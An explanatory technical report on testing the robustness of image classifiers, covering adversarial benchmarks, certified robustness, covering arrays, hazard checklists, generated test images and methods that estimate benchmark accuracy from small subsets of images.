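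By their measurements, RoBIC took 43 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a ResNet-50, while a benchmark with eleven attacks took 200. Another benchmark took 360 seconds with just one attack, so running time doesn't depend only on the number of attacks. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack's four attacks, took 48 seconds. It starts a more complex attack on an image only if the simpler ones have failed.

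RoBIC doesn't fix a permitted size of change in advance. Maho and colleagues noticed that accuracy falls roughly exponentially as the distortion $D$ grows:

$$\eta(D) = \eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D}, \qquad D_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Here $\eta(0)$ is accuracy on unaltered images, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which accuracy declines with distortion. Distortion is the typical change to a colour value, in levels out of 255. Accuracy halves each time distortion increases by the half-distortion, $D_{1/2}$. If a classifier starts at 80% and has a half-distortion of 0.1, its accuracy is 40% at a distortion of 0.1 and 20% at 0.2.

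An ordinary ResNet-50 had a half-distortion of 2.77 under the black-box attack but only 0.10 under the white-box attack, which is equivalent to changing one colour value in a hundred by a single level. Training on attacked images raised these figures to 9.88 and 2.56, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77.9% to 60.8%. Across the 16 classifiers tested, those that did well against one attack did not necessarily do well against the other, which supports reporting the two results separately.

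Maho and colleagues chose RoBIC's two attacks by comparing candidates on a single network, EfficientNet, and keeping those that found small distortions fastest. The same attacks might miss more failures on a network with a different design. Both look for small changes to colour values, so RoBIC saves time partly by not testing warping, weather and the other distortions in ImageNet-UA.

### What a certificate proves

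A certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier's answer for a particular image stays the same under every change within a stated limit, including changes that no search has tried.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain one of the cheapest methods. Engineers build the network so that its scores can't change faster than a known rate $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, as the image changes. For changes measured by their $L_2$ size, the certified radius is

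$$r = \frac{F_{1}(x) - F_{2}(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the highest and second-highest class scores for image $x$. If the scores are 5 and 3 and $L$ is 1, the radius is 1.41. The runner-up can't overtake the winner unless the image moves at least that far. One forward pass gives both the label and the certificate.

A radius of 1.41 is small for a photograph with 150,528 colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly across them moves each one by less than 1/255. Sliding the photograph sideways by a pixel might typically change the values by 0.05, which adds up to a distance of about 19, well outside the certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in a position paper on certified robustness, also warn that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

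A certificate shows only that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is right. A classifier that labels every picture "badger" would get a certificate for every picture. An image that someone has already attacked can also be certified with the wrong label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a large enough certified radius.

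Other methods put fewer restrictions on the network but take more computation. Complete verification either proves that an ordinary network's answer is stable within a given limit or produces a counterexample. The time this takes can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

Randomized smoothing works with almost any network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, takes a majority vote of the network's predictions, and calculates a radius from how lopsided the vote is. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), this takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image and leaves a small chance, usually below 0.1%, that a certificate is wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a version nearly ten times faster.

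Certification removes the need to sample changes within the stated limit, but not the need to sample photographs. A wildlife project that wants to know how often its classifier gives correct, certified answers still has to collect pictures from its cameras and label them.

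## Can the factors that vary be listed and their combinations covered?

A wildlife project can list the conditions that vary between its cameras' pictures, such as light, weather, distance and background, even though it can't list every picture the cameras will take. In combinatorial testing, software engineers use a list like this to choose tests. They call each condition a factor and give it a few values, such as day, dusk and night for light. They then build a short table of tests, called a covering array, in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Stronger arrays cover every combination of values for any three or four factors.

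### A covering array by hand

Suppose the project has four factors with three values each, which makes 81 combinations. Nine tests are enough to cover every pair. To construct them, number each factor's values 0, 1 and 2, write down the nine combinations of light $a$ and weather $b$, and calculate the other two factors:

$$\text{distance} = (a+b) \bmod 3, \qquad \text{background} = (a+2b) \bmod 3$$

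Here "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. For dusk ($a=1$) and fog ($b=2$), the distance is near (0) and the background is snow (2).

| Test | Light | Weather | Distance | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Near | Grass |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Middle | Snow |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Far | Trees |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Middle | Trees |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Far | Grass |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Near | Snow |
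| 7 | Night | Clear | Far | Snow |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Near | Trees |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Middle | Grass |

Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each test contains six of them, and nine tests contain all 54 exactly once. A shorter table would miss some, because light and weather alone have nine combinations. Grömping (2026) prints an array of the same size in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*.

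The nine tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples. Night and fog occur together only at middle distance, so a classifier that fails only on distant animals in night fog would pass every test. If a classifier does badly on test 9, the project needs further tests to find which of the four conditions are responsible. The project also needs many photographs for each test, because a classifier that recognises one badger in night fog can miss another.

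### Fifteen factors with six values each

Covering arrays save much more work as the number of factors grows. Fifteen factors with six values each have $4.7 \times 10^{11}$ combinations but only 3,780 pairs of values from different factors. Each test covers 105 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 36 tests. Covering all triples takes at least 216.

Neither minimum is achievable. The remainder trick works for any prime number of values, but six isn't prime. According to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019), covering all pairs takes 37 tests for four six-valued factors and 39 for five. Fifteen factors therefore need at least 39 tests, because deleting ten columns from a shorter array would leave one that covers five factors in fewer than 39.

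*Profiles of covering arrays of strength two* (Colbourn and Torres-Jimenez, 2013) describes a construction that uses at most 69 tests. It arranges the fifteen factors in five groups of three. A 36-test array for three factors, repeated in every group, covers most pairs. It misses pairs of factors in the same position in different groups, because their values are always equal. A 39-test array for five factors, which gives all three members of a group the same value, covers the rest. The two arrays have 75 tests in total, but six of these set all fifteen factors to the same value and are redundant.

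The table gives the sizes of known arrays, but smaller ones may exist. The figure for groups of four comes from *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, in the collection of ready-made arrays from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Combinations covered | Minimum by counting | Tests in a known array | Forward passes, 500 photographs per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 69 | 34,500 |
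| All triples | 216 | 552 | 276,000 |
| All groups of four | 1,296 | 5,024 | 2.5 million |
| Everything | $4.7\times10^{11}$ | $4.7\times10^{11}$ | $2.4\times10^{14}$ |

Using fewer values makes the arrays smaller still. Colbourn and Torres-Jimenez print one that covers all pairs of fifteen four-valued factors in 26 tests.

These arrays work poorly for the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C, even though each has six settings (absent, or one of five severities). If an array uses the settings about equally often, each corruption is absent from only a sixth of the tests. A typical test would apply twelve or thirteen corruptions to the same photograph, and nobody could label the result. Covering arrays work better for factors such as light and viewpoint, which have some value in every picture. For corruptions, a tester can apply no more than two at a time. That leaves 2,701 combinations, or about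 1.4 million forward passes with 500 photographs each, which is fewer than ImageNet-C requires.

### Do failures depend on only a few factors?

Covering all pairs finds a failure only if one or two factors are enough to cause it, which is usually the case in ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two factors caused most failures, and three or more caused progressively fewer. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial software testing* reports that in one web server, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures. Two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%.

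Rick Kuhn of NIST (2016) reports no failure that needed a combination of more than six factors, in software that included browsers, servers and databases. He suggests that the way people write programs may explain this. For example, a program might run a separate branch of code when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, and a fault in that branch appears only when both are true. In 7,685 such conditions from aircraft software, the number of variables per condition followed much the same pattern as the number of factors per failure.

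This explanation doesn't carry over to neural networks. An image classifier has no line of code specifically for fog or badgers, and its answer can depend on all 150,528 colour values at once. Its failures are also a matter of degree. Suppose noise alone leaves a classifier with 80% of its usual accuracy, and rotation alone leaves it with 70%. If the two effects were independent, together they would leave about 56%. A result of 30% would mean that the combination does extra harm, which no test of single factors could reveal.

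At least one known classifier failure may involve more than two factors. In RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023), a conference newsletter, Jan Hendrik Metzen describes PromptAttack, a method that found systematic errors by VGG16, an older ImageNet network, on "rear views of small orange minivans in front of snowy forest". Apart from the label, that description has four factors: viewpoint, size, colour and background. With six values each, they have 1,296 combinations, and a 69-test array covers at most 69 of them, or about 5%. But the failure may not depend on all four factors. If the network fails on any orange minivan in snow, an array that covers pairs would include a failing case. A tester could find out by changing one factor at a time.

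In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2022) tested pairs of image changes. They made 68 corrupted versions of a set of CIFAR-10 images, using rotation, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels). Most versions combined salt-and-pepper noise with one of the other two changes, applied in both orders. They scored each network by its mean accuracy over these versions and the clean set, and by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of those accuracies divided by their mean).

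They conclude that training on images with two changes makes classifiers more robust, but their results are mixed. Training on corrupted images raised AlexNet's mean accuracy. It made ResNet-50 more consistent, but lowered its minimum, mean and maximum accuracy. Consistency here means a low coefficient of variation, which a network can also get by doing uniformly badly, so ResNet-50 hardly improved. Each training set and each test set had only 500 images, and a test set of that size gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points for an accuracy near 90%. Both scores also pool all the test sets, so they can't show whether two changes together do more harm than you'd expect from each alone.

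### Measuring which combinations a dataset contains

A tester who already has a collection of images can ask which combinations it lacks. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible pairs (or triples) of values that appear in a collection. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used a variant that compares test images with training images:

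$$\text{share of new pairs} = \frac{|T_2 \setminus S_2|}{|T_2|}$$

$T_2$ is the set of pairs of values in the test images, $S_2$ is the set in the training images, and $T_2 \setminus S_2$ contains the pairs found only in the test images.

Researchers trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how much ink it had, and its position on a 5 by 5 map made by a second network that groups similar-looking images. They then split the rotated images into those with at least one new pair of factor values and those with none.

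| Rotation | Share of new pairs | Accuracy, all images | Images with no new pair | Images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 5% | 75% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 10% | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7% | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 9% | 17% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images with a new pair, so the method can identify difficult images before anyone runs the classifier. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work by Lanus and colleagues in which training data with greater combinatorial coverage also produced a better model.

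The same table shows how much a list of factors can miss. As rotation increased from 15° to 90°, overall accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, while the share of new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy fell to 21% even on images with no new pair. Position on the map was the only factor that depended much on rotation, and in early trials that left out position, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between combinatorial coverage and error. A dataset can therefore contain every pair on a tester's list and still lack the condition that causes most of the errors.

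### Hazard checklists

Safety engineers look for missing factors systematically with a hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, an established method in the chemical industry. Experts divide a process into parts, list the properties of each part, and combine every property with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what could go wrong.

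Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, applied the method to computer vision. They followed light from its source, through the air and off objects, into the camera and finally to the program that analyses the image. This gave seven parts with 52 properties. Combining these with 17 guide words made 884 combinations, from which they derived 947 entries. The work took nine experts a year, according to a summary by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. These are simplified examples:

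| Part | Property | Guide word | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | Overexposed objects |
| Object | Texture | No | A uniform surface with nothing to match between views |
| Several objects | Positions | Spatial periodic | Confusion between similar objects in a regular pattern |
| Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | Details lost in a dark image |

Zendel and colleagues then used the list to check three datasets for stereo vision, in which a program estimates distances by comparing pictures from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task in rooms or on roads, and searched the datasets for those entries.

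| Dataset | Scenes | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | Indoor | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | Indoor | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | Streets | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI has eight times as many image pairs as the newer Middlebury set but only a third more hazards. Most of the hazards found involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or hidden objects. All three datasets lacked many effects caused by multiple light sources, the air or the camera's sensor. The share of hazards each dataset covers makes it look somewhat worse than it is, since indoor pictures can't be expected to contain road hazards.

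To check whether the hazards mattered, the team outlined them in the images and ran six stereo programs. In all 18 combinations of program and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had roughly average error rates. Zendel (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, extended the check to five datasets and nine programs, and again found that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

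These results show that experts with a checklist can recognise difficult parts of an image, but they can't establish that the list is complete. *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) reports that the list had grown to about 1,500 entries by 2018. The tests also involved stereo vision, but much of the list describes how light becomes an image, which matters just as much to a classifier. A wildlife project could cross out the entries that don't apply to its cameras and look for the rest in its test photographs.

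A hazard counts as covered after only one example, which is far too few to measure accuracy. Combinations of hazards are even harder to cover. In principle, 12 pictures could cover all four combinations of present and absent for every pair of the 289 hazards, but a typical picture would have to contain well over a hundred hazards.

### Rendered and generated test images

Photographers have to wait for conditions such as fog, so they may never be able to photograph some of the combinations in a covering array. ObjectNet's contributors could control the room, angle and rotation, but not the weather. A program that renders pictures from 3D models can set every factor. It can also change one factor while keeping the others fixed, so the tester knows what caused any change in accuracy.

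Rendering also provides exact answers to score against. A presentation by AIT (2014), the Austrian institute behind the hazard list, describes VITRO, a tool that generates test images together with the true distance of every point. In KITTI, a laser scanner measured the distances, but reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials interfered with it. As a result, the dataset has true distances for only 37% of the pixels inside the outlined hazards, where testers need them most.

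Text-to-image models, which draw pictures from written descriptions, don't need 3D models. PromptAttack used a text-to-image model to find the orange minivans. It described many combinations of factors, had the model draw them, and looked for descriptions whose images the classifier did badly on. *CNS-Bench*, from 2025, used generated images to test more than 40 classifiers on changes, such as snow, that gradually get stronger.

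Generating an image takes much more computation than classifying it, but still costs much less than taking a photograph. Suppose a generator takes two seconds per image on a chip that costs $2.95 an hour. Generating 500 images for each test in a 69-test array would then cost about $57. ObjectNet's photographs cost 25 cents each in wages, so the same number of photographs would cost about $8,600 at that rate.

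People still have to check the labels, because a generator sometimes produces the wrong object. If 5% of its "badgers" are really dogs, a perfect classifier would appear only 95% accurate on them. Such mistakes are probably more common for unusual combinations, which are the main reason to generate images. *CNS-Bench* filters out failed images automatically, which saves work. But if a filter relies on a network to recognise the object, it may also discard good images that networks find difficult.

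A picture can have the right label and still be unrealistic. Rendered or generated fog could be as poor a guide to real fog as the artificial fog that Agnihotri and colleagues tested. A tester can check this by photographing a few of the array's conditions and comparing how classifiers rank on the real and artificial versions. If the rankings disagree for fog, the tester needs photographs of real fog, however many artificial images are available.

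## How far can the number of test images be cut?

After choosing the test categories, a tester can still reduce the number of forward passes by using fewer images in each category. Several methods estimate a classifier's accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs from at most a few hundred of them. The simplest needs only a random sample, but most of the others need records of how earlier classifiers did on each image.

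### Random subsets

Suppose a tester draws $n$ of the $N$ images in a category at random and reports the share that the classifier labels correctly. If its accuracy on all $N$ is $p$, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

The last factor shrinks to zero as the subset approaches the full set. For an accuracy of 76%, testing 500 of the 50,000 photographs gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, and testing 5,000 gives 0.6. The smaller subset is enough to tell a good classifier from a poor one, but not to distinguish two whose accuracies differ by one percentage point.

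Testers often use a subset of the images when every request costs money, as Li and colleagues did when they tested commercial models on LAION-C. The drawback is that the score depends partly on which images happen to be drawn. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) examines why random subsets often reproduce a benchmark's scores well yet remain unstable from one draw to the next. Using the same subset for every classifier makes comparisons more reliable, because an unusually easy draw raises all the scores.

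### Stratified sampling

A tester can reduce the luck by dividing the images into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, and drawing a set number from each. If every group contributes in proportion to its size, the variance of the estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h w_h\,p_h(1-p_h)$$

where $w_h$ is group $h$'s share of the images and $p_h$ is the classifier's accuracy on it. Differences between the groups no longer add any error. Here is an example with 500 foggy photographs:

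| Group | Share of all images | Accuracy | Images drawn, by size | Images drawn, by size and variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 95% | 250 | 167 |
| Medium | 30% | 70% | 150 | 211 |
| Hard | 20% | 20% | 100 | 122 |

Overall accuracy is 72.5%. The standard error is 2.00 points for a plain random draw and 1.54 for a draw by size. The plain draw would need about 840 images to reach a standard error of 1.54 points.

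The last column shows Neyman allocation, which takes more images from groups whose results vary more. Here it lowers the standard error only to 1.46 points, and it relies on a guess about how much each group's results vary. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found that Neyman allocation could do worse than a plain random draw when the guesses were poor. They recommend drawing from each group in proportion to its size.

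One study tested a CLIP network on many collections of images, dividing each collection into ten groups by how likely the network was predicted to be right. Stratifying the sample by these groups cut the number of images needed for a given precision to about a tenth on CIFAR-10 and a fifth on Stanford Cars. It saved nothing on Dmlab Frames, where the predictions of difficulty were poor.

Fogliato and colleagues aimed to reduce the number of labels needed, not the amount of computation. They predicted each image's difficulty from the confidence of the network being tested or of a larger one, which takes a forward pass on every image. A tester who wants to run fewer forward passes has to group the images using existing data, such as how many earlier classifiers got each one right.

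### Choosing representative images

Two images are partly redundant if the classifiers that do well on one also do well on the other. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, use this to pick a few test items that stand in for the rest:

1. Run at least ten earlier models on every item and record each model's confidence in the correct answer.
2. For every pair of items, calculate how closely these confidences correlate across the models.
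3. Choose a fixed number of items, the anchor points, so that the other items correlate as strongly as possible with their nearest anchor.
4. Give each anchor a weight equal to the share of all items in its group.
5. Run a new model on the anchors alone and take the weighted average of its confidence in the correct answers.

If three anchors represent 60%, 30% and 10% of the items, and a new model's confidence on them is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its score is 0.71.

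The experiments used six language tasks and 87 combinations of models and prompts. With 1 to 30 items, anchor points ranked the models better than random items did. A second version of the method predicts a model's answer to each untested item. Given one model's results on 30 items, it predicted the answers to the other 842 with 92% agreement.

The weighted score is meant for ranking and is a poor estimate of accuracy. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared eleven methods on 19 benchmarks, including ImageNet with 110 classifiers, using right and wrong answers in place of confidences. With 200 items, the weighted score differed from the true accuracy by 3.2 points on average, compared with 2.1 for a random subset. One likely reason is that a single answer counts heavily when its anchor represents a large group.

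Comparing all pairs of images can also take too much memory. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* that a million images would need well over 10 terabytes, and they consider such methods infeasible beyond a few thousand images. That limit seems too low, since Zhang and colleagues selected and weighted anchors from ImageNet's 50,000 photographs in 84 seconds.

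### Ordering images by difficulty

Prabhu and colleagues avoid comparing pairs by placing all the images on one scale from easy to hard. Their method, Sort & Search, borrows from computerised exams that estimate a candidate's ability from a few questions of known difficulty.

1. Record which images each earlier classifier labelled correctly.
2. Sort the images by how many of those classifiers were right.
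3. Pick test images at even intervals along this order and run the new classifier on them.
4. Find the cut-off that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
5. Predict that it would be right on every image easier than the cut-off and wrong on every harder one.

A program goes through the test images from easy to hard, adding 1 for each right answer and subtracting 1 for each wrong one, and sets the cut-off where the running total is highest. Suppose a classifier is right on the six easiest of ten test images, wrong on the next two, right on the ninth and wrong on the tenth. The total peaks at 6 after the sixth image, so the method predicts right answers on the easiest 60% of the collection, although the classifier was right on 70% of the test images. Treating the ninth answer as an exception is sensible for predicting single images but can bias the estimate of overall accuracy.

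The researchers tested this on two collections of images. One combines 1.98 million images in ImageNet's classes from 43 sources, and they used 50 classifiers to sort it and 117 others to test the method. The other has 1.69 million images in CIFAR-10's ten classes, and they used more than 31,000 classifiers with it. Running each new classifier on 2,048 images instead of the full collection cut the total computation from 180 days on one GPU to 5 hours.

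With 100 test images, the predictions were wrong for 15% to 17% of the images. Testing more than about 1,000 hardly reduced the error, because most of what remained came from the order itself. Classifiers miss some images that most others classify correctly. Sorting with 10 classifiers instead of 50 added about two percentage points to the error.

The estimate of overall accuracy can be close even when the predictions for one image in six are wrong, because images wrongly predicted to be classified correctly offset those wrongly predicted to be misclassified. Prabhu and colleagues therefore prefer to measure errors image by image, since a method could predict the right total while being wrong about every image.

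A single ordering of the images works less well across different corruptions. A classifier trained on noisy pictures may do well on noise and poorly on fog, while another does the reverse. Laugros and colleagues' correlation of 0.10 between groups of corruptions suggests that such differences are common. A tester should therefore sort the images separately for each corruption.

### Choosing each image in the light of earlier answers

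Sort & Search picks all its test images before the new classifier has labelled any. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose them one at a time:

1. Run the classifier on all the unlabelled images.
2. Use a second model, called a surrogate, to estimate the chance that each answer is wrong.
3. Draw the next image at random, giving likelier errors a higher chance of selection.
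4. Have a person label it, and mark the classifier's answer.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label, and repeat until the budget runs out.

This procedure picks too many hard images, so a plain average would overstate the error rate. To correct for that, the $m$-th result gets the weight

$$v_m = 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{u_m}\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $M$ the number of labels the tester can afford, and $u_m$ the chance of drawing the $m$-th image divided by the average chance for the images that remained. If every remaining image is equally likely, $u_m$ and the weight are both 1. If an image was three times as likely as average and $M$ is small compared with $N$, its weight is about a third.

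With a perfect surrogate, one label would be enough to find the exact error rate. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and the surrogate gives each of those 50 an equal chance of selection and the others none. The selected image was 20 times as likely to be chosen as the average image, so its weight is 1/20, or 0.05, which is the error rate. Real surrogates are imperfect, and a bad one causes trouble when it gives a very low probability of error to an image the classifier gets wrong, because that image gets an enormous weight if it is selected. Kossen and colleagues therefore advise against using the classifier as its own surrogate unless computation is very limited, and found that a group of similar networks worked well.

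On image sets such as CIFAR-100, active testing estimated the classifier's error more precisely than random sampling with the same number of labels. It needs a surrogate model but no results from earlier classifiers. It doesn't save forward passes, because the classifier must process every image before any are chosen for labelling. It is therefore useful for new photographs, where a label may cost 20 cents and a forward pass almost nothing, but not for ImageNet-C, whose images are already labelled.

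Adaptive methods can save forward passes if they use earlier models' results to choose which inputs to run. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) runs each new language model on a small shared set of questions, finds earlier models that gave similar answers, and uses those models' results to pick further questions for the new one.

### Five methods with 100 photographs each

The best published result for ImageNet comes from *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) and relies more on how the answers are used than on which images are tested. The method starts with earlier classifiers' probabilities for every class. For each photograph, it takes the highest probability that any classifier gives to each class and adds these up. The sum is 1 if all the classifiers agree completely, and 3 if each is certain of one label but they choose three different labels between them. The method keeps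 the 100 photographs with the highest sums.

A new classifier's full output on those photographs then serves as its signature. From this signature, a standard prediction program, trained on the signatures and known accuracies of earlier classifiers, estimates the new classifier's accuracy on all 50,000 images. Of the 400 classifiers in the experiment, those published before April 2023 were used for training and the rest for testing.

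| How the 100 photographs were chosen | How accuracy was estimated | Average error (points) | Rank correlation with true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Share correct | 3.03 | 0.652 |
| Stratified by confidence | Weighted average | 3.05 | 0.762 |
| Evenly by difficulty (Sort & Search) | Weighted average | 2.06 | 0.838 |
| At random | Signature | 0.86 | 0.944 |
| By disagreement (DISCO) | Signature | 0.63 | 0.969 |

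Switching from the share of correct answers to signatures reduced the error by 2.17 points, and choosing the photographs by disagreement reduced it by only another 0.23. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found on their 19 benchmarks that random items combined with a regression (a formula fitted to earlier models' results) did better than most methods that chose items carefully.

Signatures need many earlier classifiers. In a separate test on MMLU, the exam for language models, the rank correlation fell from 0.987 with 382 earlier models to 0.844 with 30 and 0.652 with 3. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) makes predictions without complete records, so different models may have answered different questions.

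### Classifiers unlike the earlier ones

All the methods that use earlier results rely on a new classifier behaving like the old ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting the models into earlier and new ones in two ways. In the first, the new models were a random quarter of all the models. In the second, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new ones were the strongest 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points over the 19 benchmarks.

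| Method | 50 items, similar models | 50 items, stronger models | 100 items, similar models | 100 items, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Random subset with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Regression cut the error by more than a third for models similar to those it was fitted to, but roughly tripled it for stronger ones. It had been fitted only to weak models, so it had no examples of very high scores. On ImageNet, when the earlier classifiers were all below 80% accuracy, the estimates became much worse for classifiers above that level. This is a serious fault because people usually run benchmarks to evaluate new, possibly better models.

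AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, holds up better because it checks its own predictions. It predicts from earlier models' results whether the new model is right on each item, then corrects the average by the amount those predictions missed on the items tested:

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(s_i-\hat s_i)$$

Here $S$ is the random subset of $n$ items, $s_i$ is 1 if the classifier is right on item $i$ and 0 if not, and $\hat s_i$ is the predicted value of $s_i$. If the predictions average 82% over all 50,000 photographs and 80% over the tested ones, and the classifier scores 85% on the tested ones, the estimate is 82% + (85% − 80%) = 87%. Poor predictions make this estimate less precise but don't make it systematically too high or too low.

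Zhang and colleagues also state that a random subset twice as large beats every other method, even for similar models, but their averages support this only for stronger models. For similar models, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items, compared with 3.3 for 100 random items. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 photographs also beat 100 random photographs on average, but it did worse for the classifiers that least resembled the earlier ones.

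Rubinstein and colleagues reply that splitting models by strength is an artificial stress test, and that splitting them by date is closer to real use. On MMLU, DISCO ranked newer models as well as it ranked a random selection. This result answers the objection for typical new models, but it is weak evidence about the rare model that is far better than its predecessors. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that new designs or training methods could make the estimates less accurate.

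A newer paper, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), also supports the objection. Its method selects questions that are informative about the total score without duplicating one another, then fits a more flexible regression. On right-or-wrong language benchmarks, this method beat earlier ones when the models were similar, but the AIPW approach was best for models stronger than the earlier ones. When the researchers instead held out whole families of models, their own method generally stayed ahead. Stronger models therefore seem to be a bigger problem for such methods than models from an unfamiliar family.

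Disagreement between prediction methods can warn a tester that an estimate is unreliable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts language models' scores on whole benchmarks, judges the reliability of a prediction partly by this disagreement. For a classifier that might score higher than all earlier ones, a random subset or AIPW is safer.

### What the saving is worth

Testing fewer images saves little for an ordinary classifier. At 1,000 images a second on a chip that costs $2.95 an hour, testing 100 ImageNet photographs instead of 50,000 saves about 50 seconds and 4 cents. DISCO uses roughly 350 earlier classifiers. Running them all on the full set would take about five hours and cost $14, so a tester who had to do that first would break even only after testing about 350 new classifiers.

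The saving matters more for commercial models. At a tenth of a cent per image, testing a model on all of ImageNet-C costs $3,750, while testing it on 100 images for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity costs $7.50. However, DISCO needs a probability for every class, which a model that returns only text doesn't supply. Sort & Search needs only a record of which answers were right.

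Adversarial attacks also take enough computation to make subsets worthwhile, but they produce a different image for every classifier. Results from earlier classifiers therefore show at most how hard the starting photograph is, and a random or stratified subset is the simpler option.

### Coverage, cost and contamination

*LMMs-Eval* (2024), a toolkit for testing multimodal models, describes a conflict between three aims: wide coverage, low cost and zero contamination (no test material in the training data). Its developers think achieving all three may be impossible. Old public datasets give wide coverage, but models may have trained on them, and running all of them is slow. Rubinstein and colleagues cite 30 to 1,400 hours per model on eight GPUs. Fresh questions avoid contamination, but people have to keep writing and checking them, which limits their number.

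The toolkit has a short version, LMMs-Eval Lite, with 15 datasets. According to *MME-Survey* (2024), the toolkit's developers chose the items with a greedy algorithm for the k-center problem, which is to find a small set of items such that every other item is close to one of them. They intend the short version for tracking a model during training, not for full comparisons between families of models.

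The conflict is less severe for corruptions, because a program can make new foggy photographs for almost nothing, although developers can train on fog from the same program. Shortening a benchmark does not reduce contamination, and it could make tuning to the test easier, because if everyone uses the same 100 photographs, each one counts for a full percentage point of raw accuracy. A tester who uses a random subset can reduce this risk by drawing a new one.

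A shorter benchmark also doesn't add coverage or reduce selection error, since at best it reproduces the full benchmark's score. For example, no subset of ImageNet-C can test how well a classifier recognizes a hidden object, because the full benchmark doesn't test this.

The money saved by using fewer images can pay for more test categories, but methods that rely on earlier classifiers' results need new results from those classifiers for each added category. For a new corruption, running 50 earlier classifiers on 50,000 photographs takes 2.5 million forward passes and costs about $2 in computing. If the earlier classifiers were commercial models, it would cost $2,500.

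Small subsets are also poor at finding rare faults. A subset of 100 photographs leaves out at least 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a classifier could misclassify every orange minivan without lowering its score on the subset. Results from earlier classifiers can't reveal the fault if those classifiers didn't have it.
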